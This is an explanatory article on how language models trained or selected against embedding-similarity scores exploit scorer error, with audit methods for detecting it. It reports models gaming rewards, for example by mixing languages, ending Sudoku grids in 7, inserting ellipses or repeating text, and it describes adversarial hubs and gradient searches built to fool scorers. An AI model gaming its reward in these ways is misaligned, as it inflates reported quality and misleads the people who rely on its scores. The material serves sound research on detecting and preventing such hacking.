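# Fitting to noise in an embedding model as a source of reward hacking: how it happens and how to test for it

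## Embedding models as scorers, and what their noise is

An embedding model is a trained network that turns an input, such as a text or an image, into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) so that similar inputs get nearby vectors. Search engines and clustering tools use these models to find related texts. Developers of AI systems also use them to score outputs. They embed an output and a reference answer, and use the similarity of the two vectors as the output's score.

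Scores from an embedding model become risky once something searches for outputs that score well, whether by keeping the best of a hundred drafts or by training a language model with reinforcement learning over thousands of steps. Every embedding model scores some outputs too high, and the search finds those along with the good ones, so the score rises faster than the quality it should measure. Researchers call this reward hacking, and when the scorer is an embedding model, they may describe it as fitting to the model's noise. "Noise" has several meanings in this literature, most of which aren't relevant here.

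### From a text to a score

Training starts from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. For each question in a batch, training moves the question's vector towards that of its own passage and away from those of the other questions' passages. This is called contrastive learning, and the other passages are called "in-batch negatives". Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025), in *EmbeddingGemma*, trained an open Google model of 308 million parameters this way, on data that included billions of web-page titles paired with their body text. A second objective spreads the vectors out over the space, and a third pulls them towards the vectors of a larger model. None of the three objectives measures whether a translation is accurate or a task complete, which matters when somebody uses the finished model to grade translations or tasks.

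Inside the network, each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own vector, and a step called pooling reduces these to one vector for the whole text. EmbeddingGemma averages them (mean pooling) and then projects the average to 768 numbers. Other models keep only the first or last token's vector. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) appends a special end marker to the text and uses the last layer's vector for that marker.

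The usual measure of how alike two vectors a and b are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a toy model with two numbers per vector, suppose an output has two tokens with vectors (4, 0) and (2, 8), which mean pooling averages to (3, 4). If the reference vector is (4, 3), the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A second output with the pooled vector (0, 5) scores 15/25 = 0.60. Texts whose vectors are at the same angle to the reference vector get the same score, whatever their content.

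### Similarity as a training reward

Two recent systems show how little lies between this number and a reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. Their training method samples eight outputs per prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With s for the cosine similarity between output and reference, the similarity reward is

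R_sim = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ

where the threshold τ marks the minimal adequacy that the model reaches after a short round of ordinary fine-tuning. With τ = 0.5, a value picked here for easy arithmetic, the two toy outputs earn 0.92 and 0.20. The rescaling has doubled the difference between them, and it would do so whether quality or error had produced that difference.

The team built the embedding model behind s by training a Tibetan-enhanced multilingual encoder contrastively on Chinese–Tibetan sentence pairs, then froze it. Because the model is multilingual, it can give a high similarity to an answer that mixes the two languages, and without a further constraint the language model frequently produced such answers. The team calls this reward hacking. To counter it, they added a second term, R_lang, which a rule-based check of the script sets to 1 for consistent language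 and 0 for mixed. The full reward is 1.5 R_sim + 1.0 R_lang.

Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, dispensed with human references altogether. A stronger "parent" model, gpt-4o-mini, answers each prompt once. A "child", one of two sizes of the old GPT-2 model, then earns

R = max(0, cos(parent's answer, child's answer))^α, with α ≥ 1

A larger α favours near-matches more strongly. With α = 2, the toy outputs receive rewards of 0.92 and 0.36. In comparison runs on five small tasks, including naming mixed colours and reversing the sentiment of a sentence, a reward given only for exactly correct answers stayed near zero because the child hardly ever produced one. The similarity reward gave partial credit, which provided a training signal. Plashchinsky also concedes that the similarity is only a proxy and that generic or templated answers can exploit it. Similarity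 rose during training in both systems, but this does not show how much the outputs improved.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) uses the same device to train agents. A language model predicts what its environment will return after an action, such as which objects it will find on a side table. The reward is 1 if the embedding distance (1 − cos) between the predicted and real next states is below a cut-off, and 0 otherwise. The researchers report that this binary reward was less prone to hacking than a graded one. With a cut-off of 0.1, the first toy output would get the full reward and the second would get none, and a slightly higher cosine would not change either reward.

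### Three things called noise

Write S(x) for the score of an output x and V(x) for its true quality, expressed in the same units. The scorer error is

E(x) = S(x) − V(x)

Suppose the toy output with similarity 0.96 is a fluent sentence that reverses who paid whom, and a competent bilingual reader would score it 0.40 on the same scale. Then E = 0.96 − 0.40 = 0.56. E is negative for a good paraphrase whose embedding happens to give it a similarity below the reader's score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference with the opposite sign and calls it the proxy gap.

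S covers the whole scoring procedure, including the reference. If the parent model's reference answer is wrong, a child that copies it word for word still gets a cosine of 1, and that error comes from the reference rather than the embedding model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic checkers used in reinforcement learning, likewise treats wrong references and faulty checkers as separate sources of error. Both contribute to E, but a better embedding model fixes only the checker errors.

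**Variation between repeated scorings.** Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies changes in batch size, which varies with server load, as the most common source of such differences in large language models. Embedding models don't always show such differences. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) embedded the same texts five times with each of three models, in eight software configurations, and got identical vectors every time. Switching to a less precise number format moved the vectors by a distance of about 0.0006 for one 16-bit format and 0.006 for another. If the vectors have length one, their cosine with a fixed reference changes by at most the distance they moved.

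**Wrong labels in the scorer's training data.** Contrastive learning treats the other passages in a batch as wrong answers to the question, but some of them are right. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) warns that large batches and narrow domains are likely to contain such false negatives. EmbeddingGemma's training loss excludes only exact duplicates. Zhang, Li and colleagues also drop any supposed negative whose similarity exceeds that of the true partner by more than 0.1, so which labels count depends partly on similarities computed by the half-trained model. They also kept only machine-written training pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7, which left about 12 million for the second stage of training. Such a filter removes many bad pairs, but it can pass on the blind spots of whatever model computed the cosine.

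*RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) uses "noise" in a related sense. It rewards a generated social media post for its similarity to past posts that did well on Bluesky. The noise it tries to handle is in the engagement figures, since a post may get few likes because of bad timing or a small audience. This makes the figures unreliable evidence of which past posts deserve imitation, and a perfect embedding model would not fix that.

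**Fixed error in the trained scorer.** Once training ends, the scorer is a fixed function, so its error E(x) is a fixed number for each output x. Wrong labels cause some of this error, but a scorer trained on correct labels would still have some, because the network has limited capacity and some outputs are unlike anything in its training data. These errors are presumably called noise because they scatter up and down across a large collection of outputs, but the error on any single output is not random.

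Repetition cannot remove this error. Let the k-th scoring of the same output be

S_k(x) = V(x) + E(x) + e_k

where e_k is the run-to-run variation, with mean zero and variance σ², independent between runs. The average of n scorings is V(x) + E(x) plus a leftover with variance σ²/n. A thousand repetitions shrink the leftover almost to nothing and leave E(x) exactly where it was. The sentence that reversed who paid whom gets 0.96 again and again, and the average settles on 0.96 with great precision. In the data of Wang, Zhao and colleagues there was no leftover to average away in the first place, and yet the models disagreed with one another. When each of the three retrieved its 50 closest passages for the same queries, two models shared on average only 43 to 54 percent of them. Some of that disagreement may concern passages of roughly equal worth, so it is no direct measure of E. It does show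 that perfect repeatability is compatible with very different ideas of what is close to what.

Training experiments confirm that it matters whether errors are random or repeatable. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added errors to an otherwise exact checker. Random errors, independent of what the model wrote, slowed learning but at moderate levels barely changed the final accuracy. They then made the checker accept any answer that contained the word "python". The model began writing Python-like code with an arbitrary number as its result, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with the clean checker, according to Gupta and Joshi. The model did not learn to exploit a false acceptance that occurred only half the time.

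Random error can also harm training. Gupta and Joshi cite a model whose training collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were flipped. Egashira's team deliberately added errors to a yes-or-no checker, whereas an embedding model's errors vary in size and are not deliberate. But both kinds of error depend on the output in a repeatable way, which lets an optimiser learn them.

### Overfitting to the items and overfitting to the scorer

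When a score looks too good, the standard check for overfitting is a test on fresh examples. This test detects overfitting to the items, where the model has learned the particular prompts and references it trained on and does worse on others. In their comparison of embedding models, Schechter Vera and colleagues guard against this by excluding models trained on more than a quarter of the benchmark's data from their main chart.

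Testing on held-out sentences does not detect overfitting to the scorer if the same encoder scores them. Suppose a language model has learned to mix Chinese words into its Tibetan, and this raises the cosine similarity with almost any reference. The habit works equally well on new sentences, so there is no gap between the training and held-out scores to warn of overfitting. In the Tibetan translation results, similarity on the test set rose from 0.56 to 0.72, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues do not name the encoder that computed it. If it was the reward encoder, the use of new sentences rules out memorised references but not scorer error.

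Changing only the scorer instead misses memorisation, since a model that has memorised the correct references will score well with any competent scorer. A sound evaluation therefore needs new items and a measure of quality that does not come from the optimised scorer. The final evaluation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) has both. It uses 32 prompts that differ from the eight used to monitor training, and it records separately how often the checker accepted a response and how often the response was correct. The share of accepted responses that are wrong then measures the extent of the hacking.

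### Where this sits within reward hacking

Definitions of reward hacking differ in one respect that affects how to read a rising score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reserves the term for cases in which the trained reward goes up while the true objective falls. The definition adopted here is wider: the score rises without a matching rise in true quality. Since S = V + E, the average gain in score over a run always splits into two parts,

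ΔS = ΔV + ΔE

If the score rises by 0.10 and true quality by 0.02, this is not hacking under the narrow definition, because quality did improve. But four fifths of the reported gain is scorer error. Anyone deciding whether to believe the 0.10 needs the wider definition and an estimate of ΔE.

Wang and colleagues' survey sorts reward hacking by what the model exploits: surface features that go with high scores, shortcuts that imitate real reasoning, weaknesses of the evaluator, or the environment itself, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests. Fitting to an embedding model's noise doesn't involve tampering with the environment, since the scorer runs as its developers built it. Stock phrases that raise the cosine with many references belong under surface features, while a strange text whose embedding happens to be close to the reference's exploits a weakness of the evaluator. The survey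 describes the third category, weaknesses of the evaluator, as one where the model comes to treat the evaluator as an object to manipulate, but fitting to noise doesn't require this. For example, a script that keeps the highest-scoring of a hundred drafts still selects for scorer error, even though it has no representation of the scorer.

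## How optimisation turns scorer error into a higher score

The script that keeps the highest-scoring of a hundred drafts uses best-of-n sampling, with n = 100. This is the easiest case for calculating how much of a gain in score is scorer error.

### Keeping the best of n

Each draft has a score S = V + E. Assume for now that V and E vary independently from draft to draft, that both follow a normal distribution, and that an average draft has V = 0 and E = 0. The variances then add up, and the standard deviation of the score is

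sd(S) = √(var(V) + var(E))

Let m(n) be the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw and 0.85 for three, and it grows ever more slowly after that. On average, the winning draft beats an ordinary draft by

ΔS = m(n) × sd(S)

For independent normal variables, a draft with score s owes that score to V and E in proportion to their variances:

expected V = s × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

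expected E = s × var(E) / (var(V) + var(E))

The script chooses using only the scores, so the same shares apply to the winner. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Then var(S) = 1.25, sd(S) is about 1.118, and the error's share is 0.25/1.25, or one fifth.

| Drafts | m(n) | Gain in score | Gain in true quality | Gain in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
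| 100 | 2.51 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.30 | 3.44 | 0.86 |

The average error over all drafts is zero, but the winner's error is reliably positive. With a hundred times as many drafts, the winner's true quality rises by another 1.20 and its error by another 0.30. More search always helps in this model, but the score overstates how much. A second scorer with independent errors would register only the gain in true quality, which is the idea behind re-scoring.

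*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis. It showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest example, which the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is m(3), and all of it is error. Disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, but more slowly than the original article reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives an average disappointment of 0.54 instead of 0.22 when the true values are one unit apart, even though the chooser finds the best option 73 percent of the time.

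Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse* that the naive estimate of what the decisions will bring is too optimistic, although the decisions aren't bad. In the table, the draft that scores 4.30 is still the right one to keep, but anyone who reports a gain of 4.30 overstates it by 0.86.

The share of the score gain that comes from error depends on how much the drafts for a single prompt differ in quality, which a scorer's accuracy on a broad benchmark doesn't measure. In the example, score and true quality have a correlation of 0.89, which would make this a very good scorer. But suppose the scorer's errors stay the same and true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.25, as it might when a well-trained model writes a hundred similar translations. Best-of-100 then raises the score by 1.40, and 1.12 of that, or four fifths, is error.

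Real scorers can come surprisingly close to this idealised picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked with reward models, which are networks that learn from pairwise comparisons to predict which of two answers a judge prefers. A 70-billion-parameter model played the judge and defined true quality. The team trained scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons and then optimised against them. The gain in true quality grew roughly as

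√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the scorer's training data and K is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation, and the team compares the whole process to choosing among independent normal draws on the basis of noisy feedback. Under this law, search beyond the point where K reaches log M adds nothing. More data raises that limit slowly: going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the attainable gain by only √2, or 1.41. An off-the-shelf embedding model may be in a worse position, since its training data needn't contain any comparisons of output quality.

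### When more search stops helping

If selection for independent normal noise were the only thing going on, true quality would rise for as long as the score did. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derived this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and their own experiments contradict it. They also let a large reward model define true quality, and they optimised against smaller ones of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. True quality first rose and then fell while the score kept climbing. For best-of-n, it followed

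gain in true quality = d(α − βd), with d = √K

where α and β depend on the scorer. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and every further draft beyond that point makes the expected result worse. The team settled on the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with runs of up to 60,000 drafts. Some assumption of the simple model must therefore be wrong, and the two candidates are the normal distribution and the independence of V and E.

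A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. In this example, V is still normal with a standard deviation of 1, but E has a heavy tail. It is never below 0.5 and exceeds any larger value x with probability 1/(8x³). The standard deviation of E is 0.43, slightly smaller than in the first example. Outputs that score about 3 now have an average true quality of 1.9. At a score of 10, which about one output in 7,500 exceeds, the average is 0.4. At a score of 50, which one in a million exceeds, it is 0.08, so the highest-scoring of a million drafts is, on average, barely better than a draft picked at random.

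*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proof assumes that E is independent of V and has a heavy tail (in a slightly stricter sense than the definition above), and that V's tail is sufficiently lighter. As the required score goes to infinity, the expected true quality of the outputs that reach it then falls back to the average of all outputs. If E instead has a tail lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, expected true quality grows without bound. With light tails, a very high sum most likely comes from both V and E being high. With a heavy-tailed error, one extreme E is enough, and the tail falls so slowly at that point that a somewhat higher V hardly raises the probability of reaching the score. The selected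 outputs therefore have the same distribution of true quality as unselected ones. The paper also proves that a penalty on distance from the starting model doesn't rule out this return to average quality.

Best-of-n limits how fast the score can grow with n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers scores whose tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale. Normal tails correspond to θ = 2, and heavier tails to a smaller θ. The gain in score then grows at most on the order of (log n)^(1/θ). Going from 100 drafts to 10,000 doubles log n, which multiplies this expression by 1.4 for θ = 2 and by 4 for θ = 0.5. This bound applies only to the score and guarantees nothing about true quality.

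Real scorers may not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from Starling 7B, an open reward model, were roughly normal over 16,000 texts that a Llama chat model had written. The evidence from its scores for random strings of tokens was ambiguous. They take these results as a sign of light-tailed errors, though they observed only S and could not separate E from it.

Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so an embedding model's error can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but rare high scores can still dominate selection. If ordinary drafts never score above 0.85, but one draft in a thousand contains a pattern that gives it 0.95 whatever its content, best-of-100 picks such a draft about 10 percent of the time and best-of-10,000 picks one almost every time. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which studies scores between 0 and 1, likewise argues that rare extreme scores can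 dominate selection and set off reward hacking. A sample of a hundred scores would probably not include such a draft, so a normal-looking histogram is weak evidence that selecting from many more drafts is safe.

Heavy tails and independence together bring true quality back to average, but they can't push it below average. For that, errors have to favour bad outputs. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this is what happened in the experiments of Gao and colleagues: outputs with large errors may tend to have features that are bad in themselves. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what dependence does. If V and E are jointly normal with covariance c, the share of a high score that is true quality becomes

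(var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(E) + 2c)

They apply this formula to the case where quality varies more than error, and there the share stays positive. The formula also holds when error varies more than quality, but the share can then turn negative. With var(V) = 1, var(E) = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.5/2 = −0.25, so true quality falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score, even without a heavy tail. In their own second example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large where quality is low, and true quality sinks to its minimum as the score rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law strong when over-optimisation does harm and weak when it is merely useless.

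An embedding model can easily produce this kind of dependence. If a stock phrase raises the cosine with most references, repeating it in a text of fixed length raises E but also lowers V, because it leaves less room for the right content.

### Selecting outputs and constructing them

Best-of-n can only choose among drafts that the starting model writes. If an output has probability p under that model, the chance that it appears among n drafts is at most np. An adversarial string with a probability of 1 in 10³⁰ therefore has at most a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of appearing among 10,000 drafts, however high it would score.

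Methods that construct outputs have no such limit. Gradient ascent changes an input in whatever direction raises S fastest, whether the increase comes from V or E. Evolutionary search keeps the top scorers, mutates them and selects again, so each round starts from outputs already selected partly for their errors. Reinforcement learning changes the probability of each output. An exploit that appears in one sample out of a thousand earns a high reward, becomes more likely, and can end up in most samples.

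Gradient search can find text that selecting among drafts never would, though it doesn't automatically find a huge error. Kwa and colleagues used a gradient-guided search over tokens to find a sequence with a high reward from Starling 7B. The best one had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under the Llama chat model, so no feasible number of drafts would have included it. Its reward was still only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33.

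Training reduces a scorer's errors on inputs that resemble the training data but leaves its behaviour on other inputs largely unconstrained. Accuracy on familiar inputs therefore doesn't show how large the error E is on unfamiliar ones, and an optimiser that increases the score S will move towards inputs where E happens to be large and positive.

Selecting from sampled answers can also lead to answers unfamiliar to the scorer, though more slowly. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and had a reward model pick one. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. They attribute this to larger pools containing more atypical answers, which the reward model misjudges.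 Subtracting a penalty for atypical answers from the score reduced the GSM8K drop from 7.7 points to 1.5, which supports their explanation.

The comparison by Gao and colleagues complicates the case against construction. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did, and true quality rose less for the same early gain in score. But true quality then peaked higher than it did with best-of-n. Moving away from the starting model gives access to better outputs as well as worse errors. The extra risk of construction is that the search can continue far past the peak in true quality, whereas best-of-n slows down because each further step in m(n) takes many times more drafts.

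### Where the exploitable errors come from

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes three causes of such errors. In noise-induced spurious correlation, wrong labels in the scorer's training data can link an irrelevant pattern to a high score. In naturally occurring spurious correlation, the labels are correct, but the scorer can still learn to reward an irrelevant pattern that happens to accompany good examples in the data. In covariate shift, the optimiser may produce kinds of outputs that the training data doesn't cover.

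Their experiment on wrong labels uses Sudoku because a program can check exactly whether a grid is valid. A small text generator receives the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid and must fill in the rest. The scorer is a classifier that estimates the probability that the completed grid is valid. Its data consists of 500,000 grids labelled "valid" and 500,000 labelled "invalid", but 500 of the grids labelled "valid" (0.05 percent of the data) are actually invalid. All 500 end in the digit 7, and no other grid in the data does.

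The classifier was 99.3 percent accurate on held-out grids from the same data, but that test could hardly have exposed the flaw. A random test set of 50,000 grids contains about 25 of the mislabelled ones, and because their labels are wrong there too, repeating the mistake counts as a correct answer. When the team gave the classifier 1,000 other complete but invalid grids ending in 7, it accepted all of them.

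They then trained the generator by reinforcement learning with the classifier's probability as the reward. The average reward rose above 0.8, and the share of outputs ending in 7 stayed around 85 percent, compared with 0.1 percent of the correct solutions. A reward of 0.85 should mean that about 85 percent of the grids are valid. The valid share stayed below 15 percent throughout, so at least 0.70 of that 0.85 was scorer error. A generator trained to imitate the 500,000 positive examples, including the false ones, got 74.7 percent right, so the bad labels did little harm as examples to imitate but ruined the result when they shaped a reward.

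The team planted the flaw deliberately, and the generator had only 43,000 parameters, so the experiment shows that tiny labelling errors can wreck a run, but not how often they do. False negatives in contrastive training give embedding models a similar weakness. If these cluster around one topic or style, they create a consistent error that an optimiser can find.

The clearest case involving a naturally occurring correlation comes from machine translation. The scorer learned from expert annotations which words in a translation were free of errors, and the experts had correctly marked 98.3 percent of the ellipses ("...") as fine. Under reinforcement learning, the share of translations with an ellipsis rose above three quarters, and the standard overlap measure BLEU never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for the same kind of model without reinforcement learning. In other runs, the model favoured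 the word "conduct" and inserted it where it made no sense. Cleaner labels wouldn't have helped. An embedding model trained on titles and body texts could develop a similar flaw if matching pairs usually share rare words, because it might then reward shared words even when the meanings don't match.

Covariate shift can cause reward hacking even when the training data contain no misleading pattern. In another Sudoku variant, every training grid ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in another digit. Reinforcement learning again raised the reward above 0.8, while fewer than 10 percent of the outputs were valid.

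In two experiments with real text, optimisation produced outputs of a kind that was rare or absent in the scorer's training data. One scorer was a classifier for the faithfulness of summaries. Its training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens, and over 90 percent of the summaries optimised for its score were at most two tokens long. The other scorer was BLEURT, a learned metric that does a similar job to an embedding scorer by comparing a translation with a reference. Training against it raised the test score from 63.9 to 65.5, but the translations of long inputs became increasingly repetitive. BLEURT's training data contained almost no repetitive text, and the metric gave heavily repetitive translations an average of 42.7, against 42.3 for those with little repetition.

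## Testing the embedding model before optimising against it

Scoring a few dozen repetitive translations before training would have revealed BLEURT's tolerance of repetition. This kind of audit needs only the frozen scorer, some references from the planned task and a few hundred test outputs. The auditor looks for outputs that score as close to every reference, checks whether the score falls after edits that should lower it and holds steady after edits that shouldn't affect it, and finally searches for bad outputs that score well.

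### What unrelated texts score

A cosine of 0.80 means little until one knows what unrelated texts get. The average cosine between randomly chosen pairs measures a model's anisotropy, the tendency of its vectors to point in similar directions:

A = (1/n) × the sum of cos(x, y) over n random pairs

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in several older language models. In one layer of XLNet it was 0.98, so most pairs of words looked almost identical. In GloVe, an earlier, simpler set of word vectors, it was 0.10. They then split the cosine into one term per dimension, u_i v_i / (|u| |v|), and found that one of XLNet's 768 dimensions supplied over 99 percent of the average.

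Which pairs come out as more alike depends on the dimensions that vary a lot, while a dimension with a large constant value just raises every cosine. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from XLNet's last layer, the remaining 767 explained only 2.8 percent of the variation in the original cosines. Nobody had trained XLNet to produce meaningful cosines, so a contrastively trained embedding model may do much better. Checking a model takes minutes and involves embedding a thousand random pairs, averaging their cosines and adding up how much each dimension contributes. It is a warning if random pairs score nearly as high as good outputs do with their references, or if a handful of dimensions supply most of the total.

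Cosines can also be arbitrary if the model was trained with a different similarity measure. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves this for linear recommender models trained on dot products with one common form of regularisation. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first number of every film vector by 10 and dividing the first number of every user vector by 10 leaves all the dot products between users and films unchanged. Both versions therefore fit the data equally well, but the cosine between the two films is now 99/101, or about 0.98. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the ambiguity disappears if the vectors have length one and the training objective is appropriate. The practical check is whether the model was trained with the same similarity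 measure that the reward will use.

### Outputs that are close to everything

Take a varied pool of references, scale their vectors to length one, and let c be the average of those vectors. For an output x, also of length one,

average cosine of x with the pool = x · c = |c| × cos(x, c)

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* to explain why central vectors get so many matches. It also makes the probe quick to compute, since one dot product replaces hundreds of comparisons. The highest possible average cosine is |c|, for a vector that points in the same direction as c. Members of the pool average only |c|² with one another. If |c| is 0.6, two random references have an average cosine of 0.36, while an output that points in the same direction as c averages 0.60, regardless of its content. Li and colleagues measured this advantage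 on a large question-answering collection and found it to be 0.23 or 0.24 for each of three embedding models.

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, studied the same effect through nearest neighbours. They count how often a point x appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points and call this number N_k(x). Its average is always k, but a few points can have enormous counts, and these are the hubs. Skewness measures how lopsided the counts are:

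skewness = E[(N_k − μ)³] / σ³

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N_k. For 10,000 points spread evenly at random, with k = 5 and ordinary straight-line distance, skewness rose from 0.12 in three dimensions to 5.4 in a hundred. Points near the mean of the data are closer to the others in any number of dimensions, but the advantage grows with the number of dimensions. Real data usually form clusters, and there the hubs tend to be near the cluster means. An auditor should therefore compute c for each topic as well as for the whole pool.

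*GICDM* (2026) gives reference values for k = 5. Without hubness, the most popular 1 percent of points appear slightly more than twice as often as the average point, and fewer than 1 percent of points never appear. The least affected case in the paper was a set of photographs embedded with the image model DINOv2. There, the most popular 1 percent appeared more than four times as often as the average point, and 10 percent of points never appeared.

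Counting the hubs among existing texts or images still understates the risk, because an optimiser can construct an output at the very centre of the space, where Li and colleagues found almost no stored vectors. Zhang, Suya and colleagues did this with images in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024). They averaged the vectors of 100 captions, then altered an ordinary image, by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, until its vector pointed towards that average. The altered image became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

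For a text scorer, the candidates should include an empty string, a polite stock phrase, the task instruction itself, a vague all-purpose answer and a string of random words. A candidate without useful content is a warning sign if its average similarity is close to what real outputs get with their own references. A high average alone doesn't prove an error, since a general text may really resemble many others, so somebody has to read the candidates with the highest averages. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) notes that researchers have worked on reducing hubness but have seldom asked whether it is always harmful.

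### Edits that should lower the score

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested a scorer with pairs they had deliberately spoiled. Their agents played games and earned a reward for the cosine between their recent behaviour, as video frames, and an instruction such as "climb down the middle ladder". The main encoder was CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into one space, which the team had fine-tuned on expert play. They took correctly matched pairs and changed them as follows:

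- **Reversal:** they played the frames backwards.
- **Negation:** they changed "do" to "do not" in the instruction.
- **Reordering:** they joined two pairs and swapped the order on one side only, so that the agent did B and then A under the instruction "A, then B".
- **Truncation:** they joined two pairs and cut one side short, so that the agent did only A under the instruction "A, then B", or did both under the instruction "A".

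The spoiled pairs kept high scores in all three games, even though the fine-tuning had included similar pairs as examples of wrong matches. The model clearly fails on every variant but one, which is a poor test because an agent that does both A and B has followed the instruction "A".

Ordinary accuracy figures had not predicted these failures. In Crafter, a survival game, about 98 percent of the held-out pairs that the fine-tuned encoder accepted were correct. Yet agents trained with its reward scored 9.4 and 10.8, compared with 16.8 for an agent trained only on the game's own reward. Some of this gap is due to the fixed list of instructions, which Huang and colleagues concede held agents back in this game. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected rewards for falling off cliffs. The team also built artificial rewards with known faults and found that false rewards did more damage than missing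 ones. This is a reason to spend more of the audit on bad outputs that score high than on good outputs that score low.

The text version of this probe gives equally bad results. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a safety check in a working agent system. The check raises an alarm if the cosine between a rewritten instruction and the original falls below 0.60. Frias tried 56 edits that broke the meaning, and the alarm caught none of them, because the lowest cosine was 0.832. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in a longer sentence left the cosine at 0.96. Fifteen faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so no cut-off could have separated the two groups. Edits that weakened "must" to "should" were even harder to detect than negations. In one of the two test sets, every such edit scored higher than every faithful rewrite.

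The design of the test pairs strongly affects such results. A reversal typically changes one or two words, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly all of them. Frias measures word overlap as the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both. "Withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" share three of five words, an overlap of 0.6. In naturally written pairs, the average overlap with the original was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for fully reworded paraphrases. With all nine encoder set-ups, reversals almost always scored as more similar to the original than these paraphrases did. That alone doesn't show that the encoders miss the meaning, because they may respond to meaning but respond more strongly to wording.

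To separate the two, Frias wrote four variants of each original:

| | Most words kept | Most words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | light rewording | full paraphrase |
| Opposite meaning | small reversing edit | reversal in new words |

With word overlap held equal, a same-meaning text had a 44 to 82 percent chance of outscoring an opposite-meaning one, depending on the encoder and task. The audited system's encoder did no better than guessing, which would give 50 percent. The two strongest encoders, BGE and mxbai, reached 79 to 90 percent when both texts kept most of the original's words. These figures are rough because the tests used only ten pairs per cell and one annotator.

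The matched comparison is useful for choosing between encoders, but the unmatched one is the better guide to what a reward will encourage, because nothing makes an optimiser hold word overlap constant. If copying the reference with one crucial word wrong gets a higher reward than a correct answer in different words, training will favour the copy. Frias also found that the best cut-off differed between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs by 0.11 to 0.56 in cosine similarity. This is a problem for rewards with a fixed threshold, such as the one for agents that predict their environment's next state.

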